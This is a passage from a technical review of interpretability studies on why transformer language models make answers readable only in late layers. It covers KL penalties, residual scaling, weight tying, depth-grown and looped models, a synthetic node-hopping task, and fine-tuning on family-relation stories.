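| 90 degrees, then 0 degrees | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 | 33.0 and 20.6 |
| 90 degrees, then 0 degrees, with dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 |
| 90 degrees, then 0 degrees, with sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 |

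With a fixed rotation, the residual stream turned towards the final logits at layer 6, about three layers before ordinary models reach their final answers. According to Oskin, however, these models still produce their answers as late as ordinary ones do, so the result is not strong evidence that training can move output alignment to an earlier layer. The penalty seems to have shifted the general direction of the logits without changing the layer at which the correct token has the highest logit.

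Oskin trained 25 models with 13 different rotations, and all reached about the same quality. Two ordinary models with different seeds represented their concepts in unrelated directions, even after Oskin had matched their output directions. An explanation of why alignment occurs at a particular layer therefore can't depend on which directions a model uses for its concepts.

Oskin trained all of these models at one size, with one architecture, on a single collection of web text. The averages also leave out failed runs, and nearly half of the ordinary runs failed. If a penalty makes the weaker models fail completely, leaving them out makes the penalty look less harmful than it is. There were also few runs, so even the difference between nine usable runs out of nine and five out of nine would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

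### Weakening the link to the current token

Lys and colleagues suspect the residual connections, which add each block's input to its output and so carry the current token's embedding through every layer. If what remains of that embedding interferes with predicting the next token, weakening the residual connections should reduce that interference.

Lys and colleagues tested this in separate models with 12 layers and 150 million parameters. They changed one layer l at a time, using a factor α below 1:

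h_l = α·h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

Weakening the connection consistently lowered the error on new text only at the first layer. The last layer was second best. A model that could learn during training where to weaken the connection also weakened it at the last layer, and it did better than models with a fixed choice. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the readings shift from the current token to the next at around layer 17, about two thirds of the way through the network, which would correspond to layer 8 of 12. The location of the shift therefore did not predict the best layer at which to weaken the connection.

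The equation suggests why. Weakening the connection at layer l shrinks everything already in the stream:

h_l = α·(h_0 + outputs of blocks 1 to l−1) + output of block l

At layer 1, this shrinks only the embedding. At layer 8, it also shrinks the output of the first seven blocks, including any information needed for the prediction. It therefore makes sense to reduce the current token's influence at the first layer, regardless of where the shift occurs. The small models may also shift at a different relative depth from Gemma.

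On four sets of text, the learned version raised the score by only 0.29 to 0.76 points, which might be due to differences between seeds. Lys and colleagues report that it reduced the mismatch between input and output, but they don't report the layer at which the shift then occurred. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether residual connections determine the depth of alignment.

The embedding matrix is another possible source of mismatch. Some models are tied, meaning that they use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the KL divergence between the tuned lens's prediction and the model's final prediction was 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed in later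 layers.

The tied matrix was more like the untied model's output matrix than its input matrix, with average cosines of 0.72 and 0.53 after a linear map to line up the matrices. Lopardo and colleagues traced this to the start of training, when about 70% of the learning signal for the shared matrix came from its use at the output. They then trained a tied model in which they multiplied the signal from the input side by five. After 10,000 steps, its matrix was slightly less like an output matrix (0.369 instead of 0.384) and slightly more like an input matrix (0.222 instead of 0.216).

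This is causal evidence about the shape of the matrix, but not about the layer at which answers become output-aligned. The comparison of tuned lenses concerns layers, but it used one run of each kind, and the two models were trained on different versions of the data. Tying is also unlikely to be the main cause of late alignment, because Billa found the same late rise in Gemma-2-2B, which ties its matrices, and in Llama-3.1-8B, which does not.

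### Growing a model during training

Stronger evidence comes from models that have the same final architecture but reached it in different ways. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, and two models that started with four layers. At each stage, they copied four layers from the middle of the network and inserted the copies there, and the copies then learned separately from the originals. They copied different middle layers in each of the two models. Both models reached 24 layers after about 121,000 of 200,000 training steps.

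Kapl and colleagues applied the tuned lens to problems that require finding a variable's value after several assignments. The ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. On mathematics problems and questions that require several facts, skipping late layers also affected later tokens more in the grown models than in the ordinary one. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found that the later layers of ordinary models contribute little.

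Training history can therefore change the depth at which an answer becomes readable, even when the finished architecture is the same. Although its answers became readable at later layers, the better of the two grown models predicted ordinary text as well as the ordinary model did. It also averaged 47.3% accuracy on simple copying and variable-tracking tasks, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary model.

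Answers may appear at later layers because new layers always go into the middle of the network. From the second stage on, the same four layers stay next to the output. If they learn to write answers while the network has eight layers, they may keep doing so when it has 24. Adding new layers at the end instead would test this explanation.

The tuned lens includes a learned correction, so the later answers may reflect when information became available to the lens more than when it became aligned with the output. The pattern was also less consistent in models with 32 layers and 360 million parameters. On questions that need several facts, only one of the two smaller grown models relied more on later layers than the ordinary model did.

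The same study tested LayerNorm scaling, an architectural change that other researchers had designed to make later layers more useful. It divides the normalised input of layer l by √l, so the input to layer 16 is a quarter of its usual size. This is meant to stop the residual stream from growing so large that later layers hardly affect it. In these models, however, accuracy levelled off even earlier than in the ordinary model. The architecture can evidently also influence the depth at which accuracy levels off, but the effect here was the opposite of what the theory behind LayerNorm scaling predicted.

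A follow-up, *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), examined looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. Looping four layers six times gives 24 steps with the weights of four layers. Like the grown models, the looped ones kept improving their answers until late in the network. Their attention outputs also rose and fell in a cycle of four layers. In both kinds of model, training makes similar computations available at several depths, which may let the network continue a calculation in layers that an ordinary model hardly uses.

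### A task with known intermediate steps

In ordinary language tasks, it is rarely clear which intermediate results a model should have. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an artificial task. The prompt names a starting node and lists, in random order, the links of a closed chain of 16 numbered nodes. The model has to say which node comes a given number of hops after the start. To go four hops forward, it can find the nodes after one, two and three hops as intermediate results.

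One study compared a model that loops four layers eight times with an ordinary model that has 32 separate layers and about eight times as many parameters. It then used linear probes at the position just before the answer to find where each node became decodable on four-hop questions.

| Model | Learning rate | Runs that solved the task | Depth at which nodes became decodable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
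| Looped | 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | answer first decodable in layers 13 to 24 |
| Separate layers | 0.0003 | 4 of 5 | almost every node at layer 25 or later |
| Separate layers | 0.001 | 0 of 5 | at most the first node, at layer 27 or later |
| Separate layers, extra training signal | 0.001 | 2 of 5 | from layer 10 or 16 on |

In one successful run with separate layers, the three intermediate nodes and the answer all became decodable between layers 26 and 30. Having to do the hops in order can't explain why this happened so late, because all four took only about five layers. The earlier layers may still have done necessary work that probes at the last position would miss. They could have combined several links at the positions where the prompt lists them, and late attention could then have collected the results, as in the toy network Fetch.

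The extra training signal trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the next token through the model's own unembedding. This made the nodes decodable at much earlier layers, which suggests that ordinary models make them decodable late partly because the training loss applies only to the final output. But without the extra signal, the model solved the task only at a lower learning rate, so no two successful models differ only in the signal.

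The signal helped in Sesodia and colleagues' models, but Oskin's KL penalty, which also trained intermediate layers to predict through the unembedding, lowered quality. Differences in the setups may explain this. Sesodia and colleagues applied their signal at only three layers and with a small weight, and their models had to learn only one task, while Oskin's had to predict all kinds of text.

The looped models provide more evidence that a step can take more layers than it needs. On eight-hop questions, models that looped two layers 16 times usually advanced about one hop per iteration, or one hop every two layers. Models that looped four layers eight times also advanced about one hop per iteration, which is one hop every four layers. Both kinds have a total depth of 32 layers. The pace therefore depended on how the architecture divided the layers, not only on the minimum depth a hop requires.

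Sesodia and colleagues also checked whether the looped model uses these nodes. Partway through one question, they replaced the model's activations with those from a second question that had a different starting node. In two of three runs, the model then finished the second question's walk whenever the swap came after the second iteration or later. The logit lens followed every hop in only one run of each design, so the nodes were less reliably aligned with the output than they were decodable.

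Looping made answers appear earlier in the hopping task, but in the language models of Kapl and colleagues it kept answers changing until later layers. Looping may spread a calculation over the available layers, which would explain both results. It would delay the answer in the ordinary language model, which had finished its variable problems by layer 18 of 24, and bring it forward in the ordinary model on the hopping task, where all the visible progress came in the last quarter of the network. However, the two studies used different tasks and different lenses or probes, and the models on the hopping task had at most 26 million parameters.

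### Fine-tuning and harder questions

Researchers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a particular task. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* used this approach to study whether harder questions take more layers. The prompts are short stories about families. For example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories require the model to combine up to ten relationships.

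In pretrained models, the logit lens began to favour words for relatives about two thirds of the way through the network. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, it rose at the same layer for every length. Activation patching gave somewhat different evidence of adaptation, because information about a relationship moved to other tokens sooner in longer stories.

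The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections, in this case only to attention. Both kinds of model learned to solve new stories of the same lengths as the training stories.

With LoRA, words for relatives appeared at about the same depth as before, and accuracy rose at similar layers for short and long chains. Full fine-tuning made these words appear much earlier, particularly in larger models, and accuracy rose at later layers for harder stories. Since the architecture did not change, further training must have moved the layer at which the words became aligned with the output.

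Full fine-tuning also destroyed the models' ability to predict ordinary text. GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 14.2 to more than 1,000, while LoRA left it at about 14.5. The paper suggests that a model has to use some early layers for general language processing, which would limit how early it can begin a specific calculation. This could be an important reason for late alignment.

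But LoRA, unlike the other method, also left the feed-forward parts unchanged, and in Oskin's models these parts write nearly all of the answer. LoRA may have failed to move the answer because it couldn't change the parts that write it. Fine-tuning every weight on a mixture of family stories and ordinary text would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model kept its general abilities and the words for relatives still appeared early, the need to process ordinary text could not explain why they had appeared late.

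It is also weaker evidence if words for relatives appear early than if the right answer does. The fully fine-tuned models learned to produce only 14 words, so an early layer could make all of them more likely on every prompt before the model had computed the relationship. The accuracy differences between short and long chains are better evidence that training changed how early the models compute their answers.

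*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found instead that pretrained models make effective use of about the same share of their layers when questions are harder, when the models are larger, and after training on long chains of written reasoning. The family study attributes the disagreement to its own more precise definition of difficulty and to the earlier study's use of averages over many answer tokens. Such averages could hide small changes at the one token where the model finds an answer.

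The family study also found that words for relatives appeared earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. Because the architectures are similar, the researchers suspect that differences in training explain the contrast. But the models also differ in size and number of layers, and their developers changed many parts of the training at once, so this comparison can't identify which part matters.
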